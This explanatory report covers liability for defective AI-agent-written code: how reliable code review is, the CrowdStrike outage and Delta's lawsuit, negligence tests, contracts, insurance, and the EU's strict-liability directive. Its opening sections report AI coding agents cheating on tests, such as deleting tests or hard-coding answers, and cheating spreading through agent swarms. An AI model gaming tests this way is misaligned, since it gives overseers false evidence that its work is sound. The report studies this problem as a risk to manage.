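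Cheating makes a passing test weaker evidence that the code works. Suppose two agents each get 100 tasks and honestly solve 80 of them. The first also passes the tests on one more task by cheating, so 81 of its changes pass and about 1% of those are fakes. The second cheats successfully on 12 more, so 92 pass and 13% of those are fakes. The second agent has better test results but has done no more useful work.

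A company's rules may also encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, using six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by others. Among agents that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents still cheated.

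A company with many agents working in one codebase should probably worry about this. Agents read existing code before they add to it, so a cheat that gets past review might serve as an example to later agents. Vaid tested agents that shared a record of their submissions, which differs somewhat from a codebase, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect carries over.

People who use agents at work report test tampering. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents' behaviour, 45 of which an AI model classed as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can only report tampering they notice, so the collection can't show how common tampering is.

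A person who reads the diff has a good chance of catching the cruder cheats. A deleted test shows up as a block of removed lines, and an answer hard-coded for one input looks odd to a programmer. But the reviewer has to read the changes to the tests as well as the program, and someone who approves because the tests passed will miss the cheat. The risk is greater where agents may repair tests with no human involved, as they may at Anthropic.

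### How many defects reviewers find

The evidence so far shows that tests miss problems a maintainer would care about, but it doesn't show that a busy reviewer will catch them. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and few engineers are paid this way to review code.

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by giving them code with known defects. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013) reports that 30 developers were hired to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and on average they found between two and three. More experienced developers were not reliably better. The developers had never seen the application before, so a long-standing maintainer might do better, but the result still suggests that a single approval may not keep out a security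 hole.

Adding a second reviewer does not double the number of defects found. If each of two reviewers independently finds a third of the defects, together they find about 56%. In practice they will find fewer, because some defects are hard for everyone to find.

Telling reviewers what to look for seems to help a great deal. In an experiment with 150 developers, *Less Is More* (2022) found that asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to spot a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference. A company could apply this with little effort by including a note in each pull request on what would happen if the change were wrong. In the invoice example, a note that a mistake could expose customers' bills might have led the reviewer to wonder about the app.

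The size of a change also affects how well people review it. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) added extra defects to one small change and two larger ones, then asked 50 people, mostly professional developers, to review them. The reviewers were significantly more effective on the small change. The researchers also measured working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. Reviewers with more of it were somewhat better at finding defects that can only be seen by connecting separate parts of the code, but it made almost no difference for other defects.

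Large changes make agents' work harder to review. The human changes in METR's study averaged about 17 lines, which a maintainer can read closely in a few minutes. Agents can produce hundreds of lines just as easily, which gives reviewers more code to check and makes them worse at checking it. A reviewer could fairly easily question the duplicated access rule in the invoice example in a ten-line diff, but could easily overlook it in a 600-line one.

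One remedy is to make agents submit their work in smaller pieces. An agent can easily split a 900-line change into nine pull requests, each easier to read. But a defect may come from how the third interacts with the seventh, and a reviewer who sees them on different days could approve both without noticing it.

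## Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike and who pays for a faulty change

When tests and reviewers both miss a defect, someone other than the company that wrote the code often pays for the damage. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Jones in The Register. The lawsuits that followed, especially one from Delta Air Lines, show how US law treats a badly checked change. AI-written code played no part in the outage, but a court would probably start from the same rules if an AI agent had written the change.

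### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine instead of closing one program. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors small files that describe suspicious behaviour, so that they can detect new kinds of attack without changes to their code.

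CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash. In February 2024, the company released a sensor that could detect attackers abusing the channels that Windows programs use to exchange information. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, pieces of information that a file can tell the sensor to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This mismatch did no harm for five months because every file had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never needed to look at the missing input.

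On 19 July, a new file required a particular value in the 21st position of a list. The list had only 20 items, so the sensor read past its end into other memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had software that checked each file before release, but it compared the file with the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and so found nothing wrong. The 12 automated tests from the feature's development also missed the problem because they all used a wildcard in the 21st position. A single test with a specific value there would very likely have crashed a test machine in February. The sensor also lacked a bounds check, a line or two of code that confirms an item exists before the program reads it. CrowdStrike added one six days after the outage.

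The company also skipped a staged release of the file, which would probably have prevented most of the damage. The file crashed a computer the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, so if the company had sent it to a few thousand computers first, it would have seen them go offline.

None of the six findings in CrowdStrike's analysis is about a missing human approval. A careful reviewer could have caught the mistake in February by comparing the definition with the code. A reviewer who saw only the July file would have been much less likely to catch it, because the file was valid according to the definition. CrowdStrike classes these files as configuration data, not code, so a rule requiring human approval only for code changes would not have applied to the July file.

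Most of the fixes were automatic checks and staged releases. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and gave customers more control over when and where they receive these files.

### What Delta claims

Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled about 7,000 flights, which disrupted travel for some 1.3 million customers, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The airline put its out-of-pocket losses at more than $500 million. In October 2024, it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court.

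In its complaint, Delta Air Lines (2024) made seven claims against CrowdStrike: breach of contract, gross negligence, sale of a defective product, fraud, deceptive business practices and two counts of trespass, one of them under a Georgia computer law. It also asked for legal fees and punitive damages. Delta says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. CrowdStrike replies that the contract gave it permission, ch-aviation reports.

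Delta had good reason not to rely on breach of contract alone, because its 2022 contract with CrowdStrike limits how much either company can recover from the other. The contract also excludes indirect and consequential damages, which are losses that follow from a failure, such as lost income from cancelled flights. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects these terms to cap whatever remains of the case "in the single-digit-millions of dollars", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. A payment of $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

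A lawyer told Security Management that most cybersecurity vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, so a customer can win its case and still spend more on lawyers than it recovers.

If Delta could prove a tort, it might recover more. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or trespass, for which people can sue even without a contract with the person who harmed them. NBC Philadelphia reported that CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Delta was trying to get around the contract. CrowdStrike relied on Georgia's economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from using a tort claim to recover purely financial losses that its contract already deals with.

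### The 2025 ruling and what has happened since

Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on 16 May 2025 that Delta could pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. She noted that CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". Delta had already withdrawn its claims of product liability and deceptive practices. Strict liability may therefore play no part in this case, although it is central to the European Union's new rules on defective software.

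CRN and Transportation Today say the judge dismissed the fraud claim, while ch-aviation says everything except the two withdrawn claims could proceed. The sentence that CRN and Transportation Today both quote rejects only a claim about statements made before the contract date of 30 June 2022, so a narrower fraud claim about later statements may have survived.

At this stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Transportation Today notes that Georgia's standard is especially generous to plaintiffs, since a judge can dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail.

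The judge was less sympathetic to Delta about money. She found its arguments against the economic loss rule unpersuasive, and said that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have written their contract to avoid the rule. This is a bad sign for Delta's attempt to recover $500 million. But the "single-digit millions" figure is an estimate by CrowdStrike's lawyer, not a finding by the court. It also isn't yet clear how much the liability cap will protect CrowdStrike, because courts in some states won't enforce a cap that protects a grossly negligent company. This is one reason plaintiffs allege gross negligence.

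The case has moved slowly since then. In its report for the quarter ended 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the case was still in discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses. There has been no public sign of a trial or settlement since.

Passengers who sued CrowdStrike did worse than Delta. A federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because the US airline deregulation law bars state-law claims related to airline services. CrowdStrike (2025) quotes the court as saying that the law applied even though the passengers had sued CrowdStrike and not an airline. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. The dismissal did not depend on how carefully CrowdStrike had tested its update.

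The outage has still cost CrowdStrike about $196 million in legal, professional and other expenses. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts, lists $60.1 million in one fiscal year and $117.7 million in the next, after insurance, and the following quarter added $18.1 million. The total covers much more than Delta's lawsuit, but it is many times what CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to recover. Even a company with well-drafted contracts can save a lot of money by keeping a defect out of its product.

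### What a plaintiff has to prove

In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law will compensate. The plaintiff generally has to show that each of these is more likely than not. Delta could prove that CrowdStrike tested its file badly and still recover little, because the contract and the economic loss rule may limit what it can claim.

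Delta also has to show that CrowdStrike caused its losses. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five, according to Jones. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old computer systems and say that it turned down their help. Delta says that CrowdStrike's offer came too late. CrowdStrike filed its own lawsuit on the same day as Delta, claiming that the airline's negligence caused many of the cancellations. The US government has closed its investigation into Delta's handling of the disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. If a court decides that a well-run airline would have recovered in three days, it could hold that CrowdStrike isn't responsible for Delta's losses on the last two.

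Delta's evidence of carelessness looks stronger, because CrowdStrike has published an account of the missing test, the missing bounds check and the lack of a staged release. But gross negligence is harder to prove than ordinary negligence, because in Georgia it means roughly that a company failed to take even slight care. CrowdStrike can point to 12 tests, a stress test and software that checked every file. Delta will presumably answer that these matter little if the company then sent an untested file to every customer at once.

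### How review records help and hurt

Discovery makes review records important. If a company says it checks its code carefully, the plaintiff can ask for records showing who reviewed the faulty change, how long they took and what they wrote.

Suppose a reviewer looks at the agent's incomplete security fix from the invoice example and asks whether the phone app uses the same check. The person who invoked the agent adds a test for the app, finds the flaw and fixes it. Months later, customers sue over a different defect in the same code. The shop can use the review as evidence that a competent person examined the change and that the shop acted on what she found. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and a reviewer can take reasonable care and still miss a defect.

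If the invoker had instead replied "I'll look at that after the release" and merged the change, the same question would be some of the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it would prove that the shop knew about the risk and went ahead anyway. Plaintiffs can also use a company's own rules against it. If the shop requires independent review for anything involving customers' documents and nobody did one, they can argue that it failed to meet its own standard.

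A silent approval is somewhere between these. But a reviewer who is on record approving 600 lines after four seconds can't credibly claim to have read them closely. A hundred approvals like that would suggest that the company knew its review process was a formality.

Having reviewers write less down, which some managers might think is safer, seems like a mistake in most cases. Without records, the company would have to rely on engineers remembering a review from two years ago, and it would lose its best evidence of care along with the embarrassing comments. The engineers would also find it harder to do their jobs. Deleting records once a lawsuit is likely can also lead to court penalties.

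US rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove earlier negligence, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. Delta therefore may not be able to use CrowdStrike's new staged releases to prove negligence, but it could still use CrowdStrike's description of what went wrong on 19 July.

### When skipping a review is negligent

Nobody can check everything, so a court has to decide which precautions were reasonable. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses a well-known test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

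B < P × L

For code review, P is best understood as how much the review lowers the chance of harm, so it excludes harm that would have happened even with the review.

Suppose a review costs $200 of an engineer's time and lowers the chance of a $5 million loss by 1 in 10,000. It saves $5,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = $500 on average, which is more than it costs, so a company that skips it is negligent by this test. If the same review protects against a loss of only $1,000, it saves 10 cents on average, and requiring it would waste $199.90. With the same reduction in risk, the review is worth its cost if the possible loss is more than $2 million.

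This is a good argument for keeping human approval for critical changes and dropping it for many others. In the invented figures, the review is equally likely to catch a mistake in both cases, and only the possible loss differs.

The value of a review also depends on how many problems the reviewer catches. If a tired reviewer catches only a tenth as many, the chance of a $5 million loss falls by 1 in 100,000, so a $200 review saves just $50 on average. The company could give reviewers fewer changes to read, to help them catch more, or spend the money on something else. For CrowdStrike's file, a test of the 21st input would have cost very little and almost certainly caught the fault.

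Automated review also reduces how much a human reviewer saves. If a $2 AI review already catches nine tenths of the problems the person would find, the person saves only another $50. As automated review improves, it may become harder to argue that a company was negligent because no human read a change, and easier to argue that it was negligent because it skipped AI review. This is speculative for now. A reviewer who knows something the tool doesn't, like the colleague who knew about the label printer, is still worth much more than $50.

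A liability cap can leave a company with little financial reason to take a precaution that the negligence test would require. Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of a $500 million loss by 1 in 10,000, but the contract caps the company's liability at $5 million. The precaution prevents $50,000 in expected losses but saves the company only $500 in expected damages, so a company that considered only damages would refuse to spend $1,000 on it. Fear of losing customers should narrow this gap, though perhaps not by much. CRN reports that CrowdStrike regularly beat its quarterly financial expectations in the months after the outage, and Delta itself was still using Falcon when the judge ruled.

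In practice, nobody knows that a review cuts a risk by 1 in 10,000, and courts rarely do the calculation with real numbers. Htin worries that when the right precaution is unclear, judges rely on hindsight and assume that any accident must be the result of carelessness. A company can partly protect itself by deciding in advance which changes are critical and writing down why.

### Following a flaw down the chain of contracts

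With AI-written code, the dispute also involves the company that makes the coding agent. Suppose the online shop bought its invoice system from a software company whose engineers used an AI coding agent. The agent wrote the incomplete security fix, an engineer approved it, and strangers then read thousands of invoices through the phone app. The shop's refunds, legal costs and lost business came to $2 million.

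The shop would first turn to the software company, because its contract is with that company. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes how the two sides usually argue. The customer says it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the security hole. The vendor says that AI output is unpredictable and depends partly on what the customer provided, and that its fee doesn't justify unlimited liability.

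Morgan Lewis agrees with the customer that the vendor should bear the risk of a vulnerability that was already in the code on delivery, because the vendor chose the tool and was in the best position to test its output. But the customer should bear the risk if it changes the code without retesting it or deploys it in an untested environment. The firm says the market has not settled on one approach, so its view is partly advice on what contracts should say.

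Even if the vendor accepts responsibility, it may not have to pay for everything. Under the approach Morgan Lewis recommends, the vendor first gets a chance to correct an ordinary defect, and the contract's general cap limits its liability. If the cap is one year's fees and the shop pays $200,000 a year, the shop recovers at most a tenth of its $2 million loss. It might recover more if it had negotiated a higher cap for data protection, which some contracts have.

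These contracts can also include a promise of human review. Customers increasingly ask for set points at which a person checks AI-written work, and sometimes the customer has to do the checking. A vendor may escape liability if the customer agreed to review the work before using it but didn't. The approval record then matters even if nobody is arguing about negligence, because it is evidence of whether a party did the review it promised.

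The software company could then try to recover its costs from the maker of the coding tool, but it would probably have little success. *Navigating the Legal Landscape of AI-Generated Code* (2025), from the intellectual property law firm MBHB, says that most providers warn users that AI can make mistakes and tell them to verify the output. Disclaimers in the providers' terms also make the business using the code responsible for checking it. These terms are reasonable from the toolmaker's point of view, since it doesn't know whether a customer will use the code in a game or a hospital. They also give the software company a strong reason to have someone review the code, because it will have to pay if the code fails.

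Some toolmakers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses or legal costs if someone sues the customer, but it is usually less helpful than it sounds. Communications of the ACM's *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* says that copyright infringement is the most common subject of these indemnities. That kind of indemnity would help if another programmer claimed that the agent had copied their code, but not the shop, whose code let strangers read invoices. Large companies can sometimes negotiate stronger protection, and users of free tools typically get different terms from those with corporate licences.

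An injured person who hasn't signed any of these contracts isn't bound by their liability caps in the same way. Matt Henshon, who chaired the American Bar Association's committee on AI and robotics, told Communications of the ACM that such a person would probably sue the user of the AI, the user's employer and the AI company together. The court would have to decide how to divide the blame.

As of May 2025, ordinary negligence and product liability law still applied, but courts had not made clear how to divide fault between the toolmaker and the company using the tool, according to MBHB. No widely known ruling on harm from a defect in AI-written code has settled the question since, though a small or unpublished case may exist. Better-known lawsuits about AI-written code, such as the one against GitHub over its Copilot tool, are about copying. Companies therefore have to guess how a judge would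 treat an engineer's approval of an agent's work, and this uncertainty may itself make them reluctant to give up approvals.

### What insurance covers

Because caps leave so much of the loss with customers, their insurers often pay for it. United Airlines cancelled more than 1,600 flights after the CrowdStrike update and puts its covered loss at about $113.7 million. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that United had to bear the first $50 million of any loss and had up to $200 million of cyber insurance above that.

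United sued the insurer Homesite in July 2026, saying it refused to pay $5 million while seven other insurers paid their full share. Much of the dispute is about whether the policy covers the $20.4 million United spent on meals, hotels and other compensation for stranded passengers. United relies on an addition to the policy that covers compensation an airline is legally required to pay. Homesite says other parties have already fully compensated United, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

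All of this depends on the wording of the policy, not on whether CrowdStrike reviewed its file properly. AI-written code could make that wording more important, because an insurer that doesn't understand the risks of AI may exclude them. A narrow exclusion might apply only when an agent acted without human approval. A broad one might apply to any loss "arising from" the use of AI, which could exclude losses from almost every bug at a company where agents write most of the code. Human approval wouldn't prevent a broad exclusion from applying, because an agent still wrote the code.

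A software company that relies on agents should therefore check its insurance policy and its promises to customers. In the invoice example, it could owe the shop $200,000 under the contract while its insurance excludes the claim. The shop's insurer might also refuse to pay if the shop's policy has a similar exclusion.

Insurers could also encourage review through their premiums. Htin expects them to do something like the Learned Hand calculation when they set those premiums. If an insurer charges $30,000 less to a company whose senior engineers review critical changes, and the reviews cost $20,000, the company has a reason to do them even if it never expects to be sued. But an insurer could easily give the discount for approvals instead of careful reviews, because it can count approvals in a few minutes. A company could then get the discount by approving changes without reviewing them carefully.

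### Approvers who take the blame

Human approval can also be a way to make sure someone other than the company or its software gets blamed. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge" and compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the rest of the car.

Htin's main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

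The driver was not doing the job, but Htin argues that people are bad at jobs like this because they lose concentration when watching a system that almost always works. They also tend to trust machines too much. In a 2016 experiment that Htin describes, a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Everyone followed it towards a blocked exit, even though it had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked.

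An engineer who approves agents' work all day is in a somewhat similar position. Most of the changes are fine, the tests pass, and the code looks competent. If the engineer has 60 changes to approve in a day, careful review may be impossible. When one causes a major outage, everyone can see the engineer's name on it, but not a manager's decision to double the number of changes. The employer would usually pay any damages, since US law generally holds companies responsible for their employees' negligence at work. But the engineer could still lose their job, and the company might call the outage human error and leave the review process unchanged.

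The comparison with the Uber driver is imperfect because a driver has only a second or two to react, whereas a code reviewer can take time to run the program or ask questions. Nothing happens until they approve the change. This makes human control of code more realistic than human control of a moving car, provided the company gives reviewers enough time and doesn't punish them for saying no. Someone watching an agent run commands on a live system is closer to the driver's position, since the agent can do damage in seconds.

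Supporters of named approval would also say, plausibly, that people take more care when their name is on the decision. An engineer who knows that colleagues will see who approved a broken payment system has a reason to read the change twice, while one who shares responsibility with a whole team may assume that somebody else has read it. Naming a person also means that someone can refuse the change. In a team where software approves everything, it may not be obvious who could have stopped a bad release.

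But fear of blame only helps if the reviewer can act on it. An engineer with 60 changes a day can't read each one more carefully, as an engineer with two could, and might instead block anything unfamiliar or approve everything. Telling reviewers what could go wrong probably does more good, since it helped a lot in the experiment on security review.

Htin wants the law to treat a company as negligent if it puts a person in charge of an AI system without giving them a realistic chance of controlling it. Under this standard, an overloaded engineer's approval would count against the company, because it would show that the company knew a check was necessary and arranged one that couldn't work. US courts have not generally adopted this rule, but a plaintiff could make much the same argument under ordinary negligence law.

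Htin also suggests making the person do some of the thinking before they see the machine's answer. A judge might have to write down their reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score. A company could try something similar with critical changes by having the reviewer write down what the change should do before opening the diff.

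## The European Union's strict liability for defective software

Under negligence law, a company whose code causes harm can defend itself by showing that it reviewed the code carefully. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes that defence for injuries, damaged homes and lost personal data by making the manufacturer of defective software strictly liable. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it uncertain whether software counted as a product.

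The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product alongside electricity and raw materials. According to its recitals, which aren't binding but help courts interpret the articles, software counts as a product whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. "Mere source code" is information and not a product, so printing a program in a textbook creates no liability under the directive. The same rules apply whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

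The directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied the new rules to products from after 9 December and the old rules to products from before that day, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

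### A fire after an update

Suppose a German company sells a controller for electric underfloor heating. A battery-powered sensor in the floor sends the temperature to the controller by radio, and the controller cuts the power at 27°C. Customers complain that the heating switches off whenever the signal drops for a few seconds, so in 2028 an engineer asks an AI agent to fix this. The agent changes the program to keep using the last reading until a new one arrives. The tests, which simulate gaps of up to a minute, all pass. The company sends the update to 50,000 homes.

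In one flat, the sensor's battery runs out while the floor is at 19°C. The controller keeps using that reading and never cuts the power. The floor overheats under a thick rug and catches fire. The owner, who bought the controller in 2027, breathes in smoke and spends two nights in hospital. Her losses total €100,000.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the test is safety rather than usefulness, the old version of the program, which kept turning the heating off, was annoying but probably not defective. The new version almost certainly is defective. Courts also consider how people can be expected to use a product, including some careless use, and a heating company can foresee both rugs and flat batteries. A line in the manual about changing the battery wouldn't protect the company, because under the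 recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The owner can claim against the company as the manufacturer. If a software firm had supplied the faulty program as a component, she could claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, she could also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there were neither, the firm that stored and shipped the controller. A shop can become liable if she can't find any of these companies in the EU and the shop doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The directive doesn't include the engineer who approved the update among those liable, so it doesn't turn reviewers into what Htin calls "liability sponges".

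It is less clear whether the maker of the AI agent could be liable. The directive's recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but the controller contains only the agent's code, not the agent itself. The owner doesn't need to settle this, because the heating company is liable for its own update. The company could try to recover some of the money from the agent's maker, but the maker's disclaimers would probably still apply, because the directive's ban on contractual limits to liability protects injured people, not other businesses.

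Because of that ban, terms limiting the company's liability to the price of the controller would have no effect on the owner's claim, even if she accepted them. National law can't cap the company's liability either. Delta's contract with CrowdStrike, by contrast, may greatly reduce what the airline recovers.

### Defences that fail for updates

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This defence is not available when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can send them. The company therefore cannot use the defence if one of its updates made the heating controller defective, even though the controller was safe when the owner bought it.

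The same is true if the defect is the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a company that could have fixed a dangerous fault and didn't may have to pay for the damage. If the company does send a fix and the owner carelessly fails to install it, a court can reduce her compensation. A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* notes that the German bill specifically mentions this case.

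Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company can't use this defence just because its engineers never thought of flat batteries. Taking the battery out of a sensor on a workbench would have revealed the fault in minutes.

A company isn't liable if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement, but no law required the controller to rely on an old reading. The company could also blame someone else, such as an electrician who installed the floor badly, but that wouldn't reduce what the company owes the owner if the controller was defective too.

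### The same fire with and without a reviewer

The company owes the owner €100,000 if it merged the change after automated checks and no person read it. It owes the same amount if a colleague of the invoker spent an hour on the diff and asked two good questions about radio interference, but didn't think of flat batteries. The owner has to prove the defect, her losses and the causal link between them, and none of these depends on how hard the reviewer tried.

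The review prevents the fire if the colleague asks what happens when the sensor stops reporting, because the agent then adds a rule that cuts the power after ten minutes without a report.

Strict liability therefore gives the company somewhat different incentives from negligence law. Suppose it plans 100 updates, and two of them contain faults that would each cause a €100,000 fire. Careful reviews cost €300 per update, or €30,000 in total, and catch one of the two faults, saving the company a net €70,000. The company pays the full €100,000 for the other fire under the directive, whereas under negligence law it would have a good chance of paying nothing if it had taken reasonable care.

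If the company's reviewers approve all 100 updates without reading them, it still pays €200,000, and the approvals have saved it nothing. Unread approvals are worth even less under strict liability than in a negligence case, where the company might at least hope that a court accepts its records at face value. The directive also doesn't favor human review over other ways of catching faults, so if a €5,000 test bench would catch both faults, the company should buy that first.

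### What the owner can ask to see

Review records can still affect what each side can prove. Suppose the fire destroyed the controller, and the company blames an old extension lead under the rug. The owner shows that the update arrived three weeks before the fire and that other customers have complained of very hot floors. If the court finds her claim plausible, it can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the diff, the test results, the agent's logs and the reviewer's comments.

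The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. But it can also make the company compile evidence into new documents and present it in an easily understood form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls this a significant change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. The law firm also warns that in many member states a company can't keep its in-house lawyers' messages out of court as privileged.

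If the company doesn't hand over evidence it has to disclose, the court presumes that the controller was defective. It does the same if the owner shows that the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Once the owner has established a defect, the court presumes it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

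Another presumption covers cases that are too complex for the claimant. If the owner still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the fire. The recitals mention machine learning as one reason a case might be this complex. But an AI-written update isn't necessarily a machine-learning system. The program in the controller is ordinary code that an expert could read.

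The company can rebut all of these presumptions, and a good review could help. Suppose the update did include the ten-minute rule but the extension lead was to blame. A reviewer who had worked out what happens after a lost signal, and written it down, could explain this to the court and point to the test that confirms it. If nobody at the company understood the change, its lawyers would have to pay someone to work it out years later, and a court might more readily accept that the owner can't be expected to work it out either.

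Skipping the review isn't itself a reason to presume a defect, since a company can only disclose evidence that exists. But an unanswered comment about flat batteries would help the owner prove the defect. The company shouldn't delay a fix for fear of weakening its position, because an update doesn't in itself prove that the previous version was defective.

According to the recitals, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All 50,000 controllers received the same update, so other owners would have a strong argument for relying on the first owner's judgment.

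### Losses that remain outside the directive

Only individuals, not companies, can have a claim of their own under the directive. An insurer that has compensated the owner can take over her claim, so the heating company may well face experienced lawyers. The directive also covers only certain kinds of loss.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The owner's medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
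| Burnt floor and furniture | Yes |
| The controller itself | No |
| A laptop for both work and private use | Yes |
| A computer for work only | No |
| Cost of recovering family photos | Yes |
| Cost of recovering work files | No |
| Stock and sales lost by the company that runs the café downstairs | No |

If the owner used the laptop for both work and private life, she can claim for the machine, but not for any files she also used for work. According to the recitals, covering such files could lead to too many lawsuits. If she has a free backup of her photos, she may have no loss to claim for them either.

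Most of the cost of a large outage is business loss, which the directive excludes. A European airline in Delta's position couldn't use the directive to recover income from cancelled flights, because it doesn't compensate companies or cover lost income alone. A passenger who only missed a meeting would also have no claim, but a patient injured because an update crashed hospital equipment might.

The directive doesn't cover the security hole in the invoice example either. Strangers read customers' bills, but the flaw didn't destroy or corrupt any data, and a privacy violation alone isn't grounds for a claim. The customers would have to rely on data protection law.

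People and companies can still sue under other national laws, including negligence and contract law. If the café company downstairs sued the heating company for carelessness, the hour the reviewer spent on the diff would be useful evidence for the defence. The same review might be almost irrelevant to a claim by the owner of the flat.

Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose the controller uses a radio library that volunteers maintain, and a bug in the library causes the fire. The volunteers aren't liable, but the heating company is, because it built the library into a product and sold it. The company therefore has good reason to check code it gets for free. The exemption doesn't apply to software supplied for a price. It also doesn't apply to software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the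 data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Claimants have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A company may therefore need to explain a change long after the people who approved it have left.

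### Late countries and old controllers

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs by late summer 2026. Twelve other member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany caught up in October, when its parliament passed the new law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria still had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

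This matters because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. Courts in a country that is late to adopt the directive must interpret their existing law in line with it as far as the wording allows, but that may not give the person the same protection. For a while, the owner of the flat might have a much easier case in Cologne than in Vienna.

Countries are not supposed to make the rules stricter or more lenient, but they have some choices. Finland is continuing to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases. It isn't clear that the directive permits this.

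Controllers already installed generally stay under the old rules, but an update can modify a product so substantially that the law treats it as a new one. Where no more specific safety rules apply, an update does this if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new hazard. An update that lets a simple timer control a gas boiler might qualify, but a small fix to how the controller handles lost signals probably wouldn't.

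### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) regulates the security of digital products before harm occurs, whereas the directive provides for compensation afterwards. The act is a regulation, so it applies without national laws to implement it. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including the heating controller.

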